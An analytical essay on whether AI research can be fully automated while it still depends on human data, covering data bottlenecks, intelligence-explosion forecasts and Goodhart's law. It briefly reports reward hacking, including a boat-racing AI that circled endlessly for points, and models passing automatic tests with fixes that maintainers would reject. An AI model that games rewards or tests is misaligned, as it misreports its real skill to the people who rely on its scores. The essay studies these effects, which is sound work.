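A hypothetical laboratory, with figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy, spends $20 billion a year on compute, $3 billion on staff and $1 billion on human data. It then replaces all its staff with AI systems that cost $3 billion in compute to run. Two thirds of the data bill pays the people who write, demonstrate and grade, and the vendors keep the rest for software, offices and profit. The last row of the table assumes that compute has the same network-adjusted share as American electronics, about 50%, and counts the vendors' third as capital.

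| | With human staff | After AI replaces the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $20bn | $23bn |
| Staff | $3bn | $0 |
| Human data | $1bn | $1bn |
| Capital share | 83% | 96% |
| Wages of staff and data workers, as a share of spending | 15.3% | 2.8% |
| Network-adjusted capital share | 43% | 49% |

By the simple measure, the laboratory looks almost fully automated, since it employs no researchers and spends 96% of its money on compute. The other 4% goes on data, and data workers' wages make up 2.8% of all spending. At least that share pays for human labour, because the vendors also employ office staff and people work in chip factories and power stations.

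The network-adjusted share, by contrast, rises only from 43% to 49%, because the laboratory has replaced its own employees with machines that other people worked to produce. The 50% assumption is crude and probably too low for AI computing, since the leading chip designers make large profits, which count as payments to capital. But even if compute had a network-adjusted share of 80%, the laboratory's compute bill would include $4.6 billion in wages, about seven times the wages in its data bill.

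The simple capital share includes the data bill but doesn't show how much of it is human labour. The network-adjusted share counts that labour but combines it with a much larger amount of work in factories and power stations. To measure data workers' labour, the laboratory would have to report the 2.8% separately, which it could do only if its vendors disclosed what they pay in wages.

### A small bill and a large effect

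The cost of an input can be a poor guide to what would happen without it, so a company that considers 2.8% too little to matter might be wrong.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the laboratory's progress would slow by 10% if it lost its staff and by 40% if it also lost its data workers. Cotra's staff-removal test allows a slowdown of up to 25%, so the laboratory passes if only the staff are removed and fails if the data workers are removed too. The AI is equally capable in both cases, and the results differ only because the second case counts data workers as doing the research.

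Losing the data workers reduces the laboratory's progress by a further 30 percentage points, three times the reduction from losing the staff, although the staff cost three times as much. The laboratory may still have no reason to move money from salaries to data, because that decision depends on the value of a little more data compared with the value of a little more research. Once it has bought a million labels, the next one may be worth only what it costs, even though losing all million would be a disaster. Similarly, a household pays little for water but would pay a great deal to avoid having none.

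The economists Jones and Tonetti describe a general form of this problem in their work on automation and economic growth, and call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their model, the tasks that people still do limit total output even when rapidly improving machines do most tasks. This happens because the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input can make up for less of another, is well below 1.

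Applied to the invented laboratory, the idea gives a simple formula. Let h be the amount of human data and m the amount of everything else, both set to 1 at the start. Human data makes up 1/24 of the budget. If the elasticity is one half, research output is

Y = 1 / ((1/24)/h + (23/24)/m)

If h stays fixed and m grows tenfold, output is only 7.3 times as large, and further growth in m can never raise it above 24 times its starting level. If each input earns what it adds to output, the same tenfold growth in m also raises human data's share of spending from 4% to 30%. Data work that looks cheap today could therefore become one of the laboratory's main expenses as AI takes over everything else. Chan and colleagues expect something similar for researchers, whose number could stay high or even grow while the tasks that need people delay the rest of the work.

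The answer depends heavily on the assumed elasticity of one half. At that value, output falls to zero without human data. If human data and the other inputs were perfect substitutes, the laboratory would lose only 4% of its output, the same as data's share of the budget. In the invented case, losing the data workers after the staff have gone reduces progress from 90% of its original rate to 60%, a fall of one third, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.1. Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity describes tasks across the economy, so it doesn't show how easily an AI laboratory could do without human data. That depends on how well models can write the examples, set the tasks and grade the answers themselves.

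The size of the slowdown would also depend on how long the test lasted. A laboratory that lost its data workers would keep the data they had already made, so its next model might be barely worse. The slowdown would grow as models mastered the existing tasks and had less to learn from them. A laboratory could therefore pass a one-month test but fail a two-year one. Losing the staff would probably slow the laboratory sooner, because experiments need someone or something to run them every day.

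A small change in capital share can also be misleading at the end of the automation process. In the invented example, replacing the staff moved the laboratory's capital share by 12.5 percentage points, while replacing the data workers with another $1 billion of compute would move it by only 4, even though the second change would remove the greater dependence on people. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last task that needs a person could speed up progress dramatically and barely change their metrics. Their example is deciding the overall direction of research, but the same would be true of data if it were the last human task.

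### The regress objection

Being important to research doesn't by itself make data work part of it, since a laboratory couldn't make progress without electricity either. The main objection to the view is that every supply chain contains people. If a company hasn't automated its research until it can do without paid annotators, the same reasoning seems to apply to chip makers, and then to the miners who supply them. AI research would count as fully automated only when the whole economy that supports it was automated too.

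Trammell's measure has this result, which suits its purpose. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab wants to know whether machines can reproduce themselves and so free economic growth from its dependence on labour, and miners matter as much to that question as programmers. But a definition of automated research that no company could meet until the mines were automated would be of little use for following what happens inside AI companies.

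The reply is to stop the regress after the people who make commissioned data, because their work differs from a miner's in two ways. They produce the data at a researcher's request, and its content shapes what the model learns. If the laboratory switched to another manufacturer's equally fast and precise chips and retrained the model on the same data, the new model would have much the same skills as the old one. If it instead kept its chips and replaced recordings by good financial analysts with recordings by careless ones, the model would learn to be careless.

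Either condition alone would count too much as AI research. Google designs its own AI chips and its suppliers make them to order, but the chips teach a model nothing about finance or law. Hardware does influence which network designs are practical, so the difference between chips and data is large but not absolute. An old web page about inflation shapes what a model learns, but its author wasn't writing for a developer. The page is part of the existing stock of text, and using it requires no further work from its author. Applying both conditions lets the view treat most web text and all electricity as outside inputs, while counting demonstrations, rubrics and preference labels made for the company as part of the research.

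The two conditions also limit which of the data vendor's workers count as part of AI research. The analyst who records a demonstration meets both conditions, but the payroll clerk meets neither, because replacing the clerk would not change the recordings. A recruiter who decides which analysts are good enough and a reviewer who rejects poor recordings are harder cases, because their decisions affect what the model learns. A company that wanted a full account of the human work in its research would have to include both.

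Data work can count as part of AI research whether or not it is paid, although this view emphasizes paid work. The volunteers who wrote for OpenAssistant knew they were producing material to train a chatbot, and their examples would meet the two conditions as well as a contractor's would. Paid work is easier to find because it leaves invoices. Another weakness of capital share is that it would not count unpaid help.

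A harder objection is that someone can meet both conditions without being a researcher. Volunteers in a psychology experiment answer questions that researchers have written, and their answers determine the findings, but nobody calls the volunteers psychologists. If AI did everything else in the laboratory, one could reasonably say that it had automated psychology research, even though the experiments still needed human volunteers.

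The view's main claim is about whether the process runs without human work, so it can hold even if data workers aren't called researchers. A psychology laboratory needs volunteers because it studies people, whereas an AI company buys recordings of financial analysts because its models can't yet produce equally good examples. A more capable AI could do the analysts' job, so the need for them is evidence that the AI falls short. This argument works well for demonstrations, and for tasks and answers that experts write, but less well for preference labels. When an annotator says which of two poems she likes better, her own taste is part of what the company wants to learn, so her role is closer to that of the volunteers.

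## The view that automated research will outgrow human data

The first two views differ on how to classify the need for human data, but both assume that the need exists. A third view is that the need will end, because automated researchers will find ways for models to learn from far fewer examples, and AI will then improve without new demonstrations or labels from people.

In a September 2026 Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson argues in detail that automated research will outgrow human data. He asks whether a shortage of data could stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster while the stock of chips hardly grows. He concludes that the shortage would slow the early stages but wouldn't stop progress from accelerating.

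### Learning from fewer examples

*The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay from Dwarkesh Podcast, says a person hears and sees about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood. A leading model trains on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. If AI had to learn every job this way, collecting the examples could take decades. In reply, Davidson argues that companies would automate AI research first, so nobody needs to teach today's models every job. The automated researchers would invent a much more sample-efficient learning method, and a model could then learn a job from about as many examples as a person sees.

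People are evidence that such a method can exist. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay addresses the objection that evolution gave people billions of years of training before birth. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The essay concludes that evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained network, and more likely found a good way of learning that each person applies within a lifetime.

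Larger networks alone would not close the gap. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from its number of parameters N and of training tokens D:

loss = E + U/N^p + V/D^q

E, U and V are constants, and the fitted exponents are about p = 0.34 and q = 0.28. When a developer divides a compute budget optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is q/p, or 82%, of the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. This is far less than 50,000, so Davidson's argument needs a new method.

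Experts disagree about whether AI can find a new training method. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, is less sure. He worries that progress may require a new kind of learning system that current AI cannot invent, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of a podcast discussion in September. O'Neill distinguishes research with a measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal beforehand. His example of open-ended science is the decision to train a model to predict the next token of ordinary text when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. An AI that excels at raising a given score might never have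 made that choice.

Davidson lists several routes to better sample efficiency. Researchers could improve the training algorithms, let models learn more from the material they are given while they work, generate synthetic examples from each real one, or search for an entirely new approach. He finds all of these promising, but says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far.

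### Methods that carry over to new fields

Davidson thinks a learning method that AI developed on programming tasks would probably be useful in other fields too, because learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to master both games, training from scratch on each. The Transformer was designed for processing text and now works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

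AI companies could also test whether a method transfers to new kinds of tasks, which evolution never did. Davidson suggests developing a method on code and mathematics, then trying it on general computer use, the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a few physical tasks. Researchers would keep only the methods that worked on all of them.

His examples are all successes, and a list of methods that failed to carry over to other fields would be harder to compile because people forget them. AlphaZero could also play unlimited games against itself, with a rule to determine who had won, and few jobs offer that advantage. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 news article in Transformer, contrasts AlphaZero's few hours of chess training with the decades that self-driving cars have taken, because safety limits how fast a car can learn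 by trial. A method that carries over well may still learn slowly if practice in the new field is slow.

This weakness matters more for driving or medicine than for AI research, where automated researchers can practise on the work itself. There, the new method mainly has to work on unfamiliar research problems.

Present models show why Davidson doesn't rely on trained networks to generalise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of task.

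### Does software progress reduce the need for data?

Davidson next addresses the quantity of training data, which has grown enormously but can't keep growing at that rate while computing power stays fixed. He replies that forecasts of an explosion are based on software progress, which he defines as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments, so running more experiments doesn't require more data.

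The recent record fits this definition poorly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models using different combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, which suggests a combined factor of about 44.

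The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection draws on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a model that predicts which pages will help. A model may need fewer tokens of the newer text to reach a given score, but only because its developers had far more human writing to choose from. So the compute needed for a given ability can fall even as developers draw on more human writing. Better network design can reduce the need for data directly, as with Olmo Hybrid's 49% saving, but it was the smaller source of progress in this experiment.

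Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity for mediocre text as well as good. They also relay a point from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that favours Davidson's view: much of the past work on data consisted of trying a change and measuring the result, which automated researchers could do quickly. Even so, once AI has filtered a fixed collection down to the best text that people have written, any further improvement has to come from somewhere else.

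### Data better than people can produce

Davidson accepts that this will cause a slowdown. He uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the quality of the best data that developers could easily get from human experts or from things people have made. An expert's recording of how to design an experiment is at about this level, as is an RL environment in which a model has to rebuild a complicated program that experts wrote.

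Below the ceiling, developers draw on quality that already exists by filtering out bad text, hiring better experts and turning existing software into exercises. To go past it, AI has to construct data that is better than anything it can copy. One way is to let a model work on a problem for a long time, checking and revising its answer, and then train the next model to reach that answer quickly. The next model can repeat the process from a higher starting point. This uses a lot of computing power, which would be scarce during the explosion.

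A problem is often easier to set and check than to solve, which helps automated research move beyond human data. A short program can multiply two large prime numbers and give a model the product to factor, which may be very hard. Davidson notes that experts already build environments around tasks they couldn't do themselves, so data can already go beyond what those experts can do. He expects improvement past that point to become harder, but not to stop.

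He also points out that in many fields the data has been getting close to the ceiling for some time. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. This is more reassuring for mathematics and programming, which have automatic checks, than for research taste, where it would be hard to show that an AI's judgement had improved beyond that of the people it learned from.

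### New techniques without human textbooks

Davidson's other slowdown comes from AI's own discoveries. He expects AI to match human researchers while learning much less efficiently. It would make up for this with speed, numbers and the huge amount that people have written about current techniques.

When AI replaces those techniques, much of the material becomes out of date. An AI that understood the Transformer as well as any person might understand its successor poorly, even though AI had invented it. Davidson calls the extra effort needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax", and thinks AI could even fall behind human researchers again for a while. A company might therefore pass the staff-removal test in March but fail it in September, after adopting a better design that its AI didn't yet know how to improve.

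The obvious solution is for AI to write up its discoveries and train the next model on them. A few papers wouldn't be enough, because the model would need thousands of examples, so AI would have to write tutorials, code and worked problems showing the new technique in many settings. Davidson thinks this is possible but costly, and notes that models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data. A company could avoid the cost by keeping its old techniques, but it would give up the improvement from the new ones.

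Models will stop being at a disadvantage with new ideas once they can learn them from a small amount of material. They might then adapt to new techniques better than people do, because thousands of copies could practise a technique at once, while no human researcher would have more than a few months' experience with it.

A reader who commented on the newsletter version of the Forethought essay questions the order of events. Researchers need taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying. As a field changes, they have to keep updating that sense from a small number of results. The commenter therefore suspects that until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, progress can't accelerate without more computing power. If so, the explosion can't be what produces efficient learning, because it needs efficient learning to begin.

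Davidson's essay offers a partial answer: AI could make up for weakness in the parts of research with little data by testing constantly and reasoning at great length. This would be wasteful but might be good enough to match a human team. The disagreement is about how far trial and error can replace taste when each trial uses scarce computing power.

### A constant handicap and a growing one

Davidson expects both slowdowns to be fairly minor, and would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long. In his example, without the data problem, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the problem, the two steps might take six months and one and a half months. Each step would take 50% longer, but the second would still be much shorter than the first.

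The arithmetic is right as long as the handicap stays the same. The table below uses invented figures in which each step would take two thirds as long as the one before if human data were no obstacle. The last column gives the total time for all the steps if the pattern continued forever.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 | 5.3 | 36 months |
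| Constant, 1.5 each time | 18 | 12 | 8 | 54 months |
| Growing by a fifth: 1.5, 1.8, 2.16 | 18 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 90 months |
| Growing by half: 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 | 18 | 18 | 18 | No limit |

If the handicap grows by half at each step, it cancels the gain in speed and progress does not accelerate. If it grows by a fifth, progress still accelerates but takes two and a half times as long, which is longer than Davidson expects. His estimate of the total delay is therefore a stronger claim than his conclusion that progress would accelerate.

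Davidson and Houlden's mathematical model, with its median value of r = 1.2, leaves less room for a growing handicap than the table does. In that model, each doubling of software quality is 2^(λα − β) times as fast as the last. Since r is λα/β, and neither λ nor α can exceed 1, the factor is at most 2^(1 − 1/1.2), or about 1.12. A handicap that grew by 12% with every doubling would therefore be enough to stop the acceleration. Some critics think progress would not accelerate even without a handicap. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

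Davidson expects a constant handicap because once AI has passed the ceiling, no later step can draw on human data either. But replacing that data may take more computing at each step. A demonstration slightly better than an expert's might take an hour of computing to construct, and the next improvement might take a week. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert observes that each further task is getting more expensive to solve. This fits a growing handicap, though his point is about the cost of scaling in general.

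The handicap could also shrink. If better learning methods reduced it from 1.5 to 1.25 and then to 1, the steps would take 18, 10 and 5.3 months, and progress would accelerate faster than in the first row. Davidson considers a similar possibility for the ceiling. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it nears human quality, past trends already reflect that difficulty, which would stop growing once AI passed the ceiling. He leans towards the less favourable case, in which the difficulty appears all at once.

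### Evidence that could separate the cases

Progress has sped up recently, but the published figures don't show how the handicap changes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's measurements of pretraining loss in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

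A pseudonymous reply in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and applied two years of human research all at once, which would explain the result without a feedback loop. The test text also came from OpenAI's own code, a kind of data that models have in abundance. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it misses the stage that uses RL environments and rubrics.

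Anthropic's overall progress has roughly doubled in speed, and METR attributes most of the change to AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion and writes that it "could still go either way". A single doubling gives only two speeds to compare, whereas the acceleration he predicts would require a series of progressively shorter steps with computing power held fixed. The companies' computing power is still growing.

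Companies could gather more direct evidence by recording, for each new model, how much computing power and human work went into making data and how much the model improved as a result. If the resources needed for data per unit of improvement rose faster than those needed for other parts of research, that would suggest data was becoming a greater handicap. Transformer mentions guesses that making data uses about 20% of AI companies' computing power, but a single figure doesn't show whether that share is rising.

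Measuring the paradigm tax would require a separate experiment. Researchers could choose several techniques that people or AI invented after a model's training data ends, and measure how much AI-written material the model needs before it can use each one well. The tax would be shrinking if successive models needed less and less material, and growing if the amount rose with each new technique.

A company could also test how much of its progress depends on new data by using its latest methods to train on last year's data. If most of its recent gain disappeared, new data would be the main source of that progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, proposes a similar test for computing power. In his invented example, a company's 2026 methods seem about three times as efficient as its 2025 methods, but only 2.5 times as efficient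 when the company tries both with the smaller amount of compute it had in 2025. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for experiments that isolate the role of data. Most of the information needed is inside AI companies, and Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) includes an argument for making it public.

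### Before the explosion

Davidson is much less confident about the period before AI can do the research. He writes that data bottlenecks might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Data on research taste is scarce, and skills learned through reinforcement learning still generalise poorly, so companies might have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the researchers' work. Creating automated researchers may therefore take a great deal of the same data they are supposed to make unnecessary. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, thinks the need for this data will slow an intelligence explosion.

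Opinion has recently moved towards shorter delays. Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the June essay, now thinks AI is at most a couple of years from matching the best human researchers. One reason he gives is AI's progress in fields with checkable answers (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He still says that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). But he now expects AI to automate research despite this weakness and then fix it, which is the order of events Davidson's argument requires.

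### Full automation as a stage

If Davidson is right, dependence on human data is a temporary stage in automating AI research. A company could pass the staff-removal test for full automation while people still supplied demonstrations and rubrics. It would meet the stricter standard, which counts data work as research, once its AI no longer needed those people. Which definition is used would change the date of full automation but not whether it could happen.

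The length of the stage would determine how much the date changed. In Davidson's example with the handicap, the whole explosion takes seven and a half months, so the two definitions would be met less than a year apart. The sceptics in the Transformer article also expect AI to overcome its need for so much data, but they think the necessary advances could take five years, 20 years or longer. A stage that long would matter a great deal to a government deciding when to act and to the people whose work the companies were buying.

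Automated AI research could outgrow human data and still use it. A model that learned as efficiently as a person would probably still start from existing human writing, which requires no further human work. AI companies might even collect more new human data than before, because AI would still have to learn what workers outside AI research do. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and surroundings for four months, which would give AI more than 300 years of experience of that job. Those recordings would help AI automate the rest of the economy after AI research itself no longer required them.

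## The view that some training signal can only come from people

Even a very efficient learner needs something to learn from and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. There are two separate reasons to think that people must always supply part of this. The first is about information, since what customers or voters want may be unknowable until they act, in which case AI couldn't work it out inside a data centre. The second is about authority, since if a model is meant to serve people, their judgement decides whether it does, even if AI could predict that judgement perfectly. Either reason could be right without the other, and they call for different kinds of human data.

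### Practice and missing records

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) frames the argument in terms of information. Tom Reed thinks AI models get good at whatever they can practise, which would explain why a model could outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize's description of building RL environments, in which one engineer spends a week on one observed failure. If practice at one skill carried over easily to others, companies would have little reason to correct failures one at a time. Dwarkesh Patel draws a similar conclusion from what AI companies buy.

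To practise a job, a model needs records of people doing it. Code is unusual because the text is the work, so a model that predicts the next line of a program is doing a small piece of programming. Most other work is recorded only in descriptions and advice. A model could predict every sentence in a biography of an American president without being able to do the president's job. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

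Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting coding models to their present level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Even ten billion hours is about five million people working full time for a year. He thinks most jobs are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet. Davidson expects models to need far fewer examples, but Reed replies that this can't help when there are none.

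Some written description usually exists, however, and it is worth something. A trainee surgeon who has read the textbooks probably needs fewer supervised operations. Companies can also pay people to record their work, as OpenAI reportedly did with bankers, so many of the missing records are expensive but not impossible to get. And some of what a model needs doesn't come from people. On the design of military drones, Reed mentions the opinions of people at the front, but also the experience of watching prototypes crash, which nobody has to write or label. The need for practice shows that models need contact with the world outside the data centre, which is broader than a need for people.

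### Goodhart's law

A company could try to avoid this contact by simulating the work. Reed objects that the company couldn't tell whether practice in the simulation had improved the real skill. He relies on Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own claim was narrower. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote him as writing that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart didn't oppose targets in general, and *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that his job at the Bank of England would have made that position very hard to hold.

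A small calculation shows how a score can mislead without any cheating. Let a model's test score be

S = V + E

where V is its real skill and E is error in the test. Suppose that V and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer who picks the best of 1,000 candidates by score will get one that scores about 4.6 above the average. On average, half of that is error, so its real skill is only about 2.3 above. If the developer could have seen V directly, the best candidate would have been 3.2 above.

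Choosing by score still helps in this example, though only half as much as it appears to. The result can be much worse when training raises only the error in the score. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It collected a high score by going in circles indefinitely instead of finishing the race. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats this as a general problem, since developers can rarely write down exactly what they want and have to train on a substitute.

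Reed's evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. The maintainers' standards were uneven, since they approved only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test score.

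The study doesn't support Reed's inference that companies can raise the score without raising the share of fixes that maintainers accept. Acceptance also improved, though by about 10 percentage points a year less than the score, and METR considers even that difference only weakly established. The models had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Automatic tests can also wrongly reject fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes tests so closely tied to one programmer's solution that they may reject other valid ones, and adds that better models make such flaws easier to find.

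A company can check a score against human judgement with a small sample. If people judge 1,000 outputs chosen at random, the company can estimate the true acceptance rate to within about 3 percentage points, whether the model produced ten thousand outputs or ten million. It has to repeat the check after further training, because the earlier sample came from a model that has since changed. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to keep collecting a small number of human judgements wherever people's approval is the real test, but it isn't by itself a reason to pay people to label most of the training data.

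### Preferences that people reveal only by acting

Reed has a more fundamental but, he says, speculative objection to simulation. He takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. Nobody can look up how many people will buy a new product at a given price. The buyers may not know themselves until they see it in a shop, next to competing products. Their choices create the information, so a simulator can't recover it from existing data, however intelligent it is.

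Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game of war and alliances. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan is useless about five minutes into the game because the other players don't behave as he expected. AlphaZero didn't have this problem in chess, because a winning line works whatever the opponent wants.

Companies already forecast demand from past sales, with some success, and better AI would presumably forecast it better, so the conclusion that nobody can simulate customers' choices is too strong. But a company can't confirm that its simulated customers behave like real ones without selling something to real ones. It would also have to keep checking, because the work people want AI to do may change as AI spreads through the economy, a suggestion Reed credits to Herbie Bradley.

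This part of the argument does require a continuing flow of human data, but most of it would come from things people do anyway, such as buying products, voting, complaining and cancelling subscriptions. A company that ended all its contracts with data vendors would still receive this information as long as it had customers.

### Applying the argument to AI research

Reed assumes in his essay that AI could automate AI research, but he denies that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. He doesn't expect a data centre of brilliant AI researchers, cut off from the economy, to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. He could be right about this even if an AI company had passed the staff-removal test.

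In July he went further, telling Transformer that models need hard-to-get data to master research in the first place. The article lists skills such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running huge computing clusters. According to the article, much of the relevant knowledge is in researchers' heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Reed left his essay's original argument essentially unchanged when he recorded a narration of it in August.

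The argument is harder to make for research than for other work. Forethought points out that an AI company can observe its own research directly, and Reed himself makes an exception for coding, where he thinks Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. Customers' tastes also matter less in research, because researchers can measure whether a new training method reduces a model's loss. If the necessary study doesn't exist, AI researchers can run it, and the new data will come from computers.

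Unwritten knowledge is a more serious obstacle. A log shows which experiment a researcher ran, but not the twenty she rejected or why. The company could record her explaining her decisions as she works. This would take time, but it wouldn't have to continue indefinitely, because the recordings would become part of the stock of human data.

Some research skills are hard to learn because results arrive slowly. A laboratory that runs 50 week-long experiments at once will get 2,600 results a year. If it also pursues ten broad research directions at once, each for six months, it will get only 20 results a year from them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's agents took on more kinds of research work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained rare. The agents were therefore producing few examples of their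 own planning for later models to learn from.

People can't do much about this shortage, because they get their results just as slowly. Reed told Transformer that automated researchers will probably be weak at inventing whole new approaches to AI. But the field has produced only a handful of such inventions, and paying more people to write about them wouldn't add to the number. Human researchers have managed to invent new approaches with the same few examples to learn from.

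Other shortages do involve people. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. He told Transformer that the work requires expert attackers and that there are few very good ones to hire. His company depends on them at present, but AI might acquire their skill, so this isn't a signal that only people could provide.

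How much outside information automated research needs depends on its purpose. A laboratory can test internally whether a model is a better AI researcher, but to make a model better at legal work, it needs to learn what happens when the model advises real clients. This matters for the companies' own thresholds, since Anthropic's refers to progress in overall AI capabilities. A fully automated laboratory with no contact with the rest of the economy might improve very quickly at research while losing track of whether its models were improving at anything else.

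A further difficulty is that research on making models behave as people intend often lacks a score as clear as training loss. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats direct evaluation by people as a baseline for judging such research when AI produces it. People might be useful because they notice mistakes that AI misses. Their approval might also be what the research is supposed to earn, which would remain true even if AI noticed every mistake.

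### Human judgement as the definition of success

A mathematician's opinion of a proof is evidence that the proof is correct, but a proof checker can show that she is wrong. If she asks for a poem to hang on her own wall, it is hard to see what could show that she chose the wrong one, because her preference is what makes the choice a success.

According to the argument about authority, AI could stand in for people's judgement almost everywhere, and people would still have the final say. Their role would be like that of the metal cylinder, kept in a vault near Paris, that defined the kilogram until 2019. Factories relied on copies of copies, and scientists compared the national copies with the original only a few times a century, but if a copy's mass differed from the cylinder's, the copy was wrong.

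People want conflicting things and sometimes regret their choices. Gabriel distinguishes six things a developer might try to align a model with.

| Target | What the model would do | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What a person tells it | The literal request may be disastrous, as King Midas found |
| Expressed intentions | What the person meant | The person may be misinformed or mean harm |
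| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Behaviour also reflects addiction, malice and low expectations |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person may still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | What is objectively good for the person | Different people's interests conflict |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

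Reed thinks revealed preferences are the signal a laboratory can't do without. Gabriel doubts that they have any authority over what AI should do. A gambling app that keeps addicts playing can succeed in the market, but few people would say it serves its users well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) finds an emerging consensus that such preferences aren't enough, and gives the example of someone who clicks on a link without gaining anything from it. One could therefore accept that only real customers can supply this information and still deny that it defines success.

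Gabriel also argues that no amount of data about people can settle by itself how a model ought to act, because what people do, and even what they believe, may be wrong. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour to learn from and which parts of it to leave out. If human judgement has authority, it is in making that decision.

### What preference labels are evidence of

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the paid contractors who labelled answers for InstructGPT were judging how well each answer met standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, not saying what they wanted for themselves. The paper concludes that these standards are the real target and the labels are information about them. A model that had learned the standards well could then, in principle, apply them without further labels.

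One proposal is that each AI system should follow the norms suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good assistant should respect its user's values, admit when two options are hard to compare, and refuse to help hurt other people.

Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the copyright holders could reasonably have a veto. Paid annotators may have no special standing in such a dispute, and pooling their answers can hide it. If 73 in 100 annotators prefer a response containing a demeaning joke, a reward model will score that response about one point higher than the alternative, whatever the joke's targets think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could instead choose annotators from among the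 people most directly affected.

The argument about authority therefore gives only limited support to the current practice of buying labels from data vendors. It supports asking the people who have a right to decide, and they may not be the vendors' contractors.

### Setting goals without labelling every output

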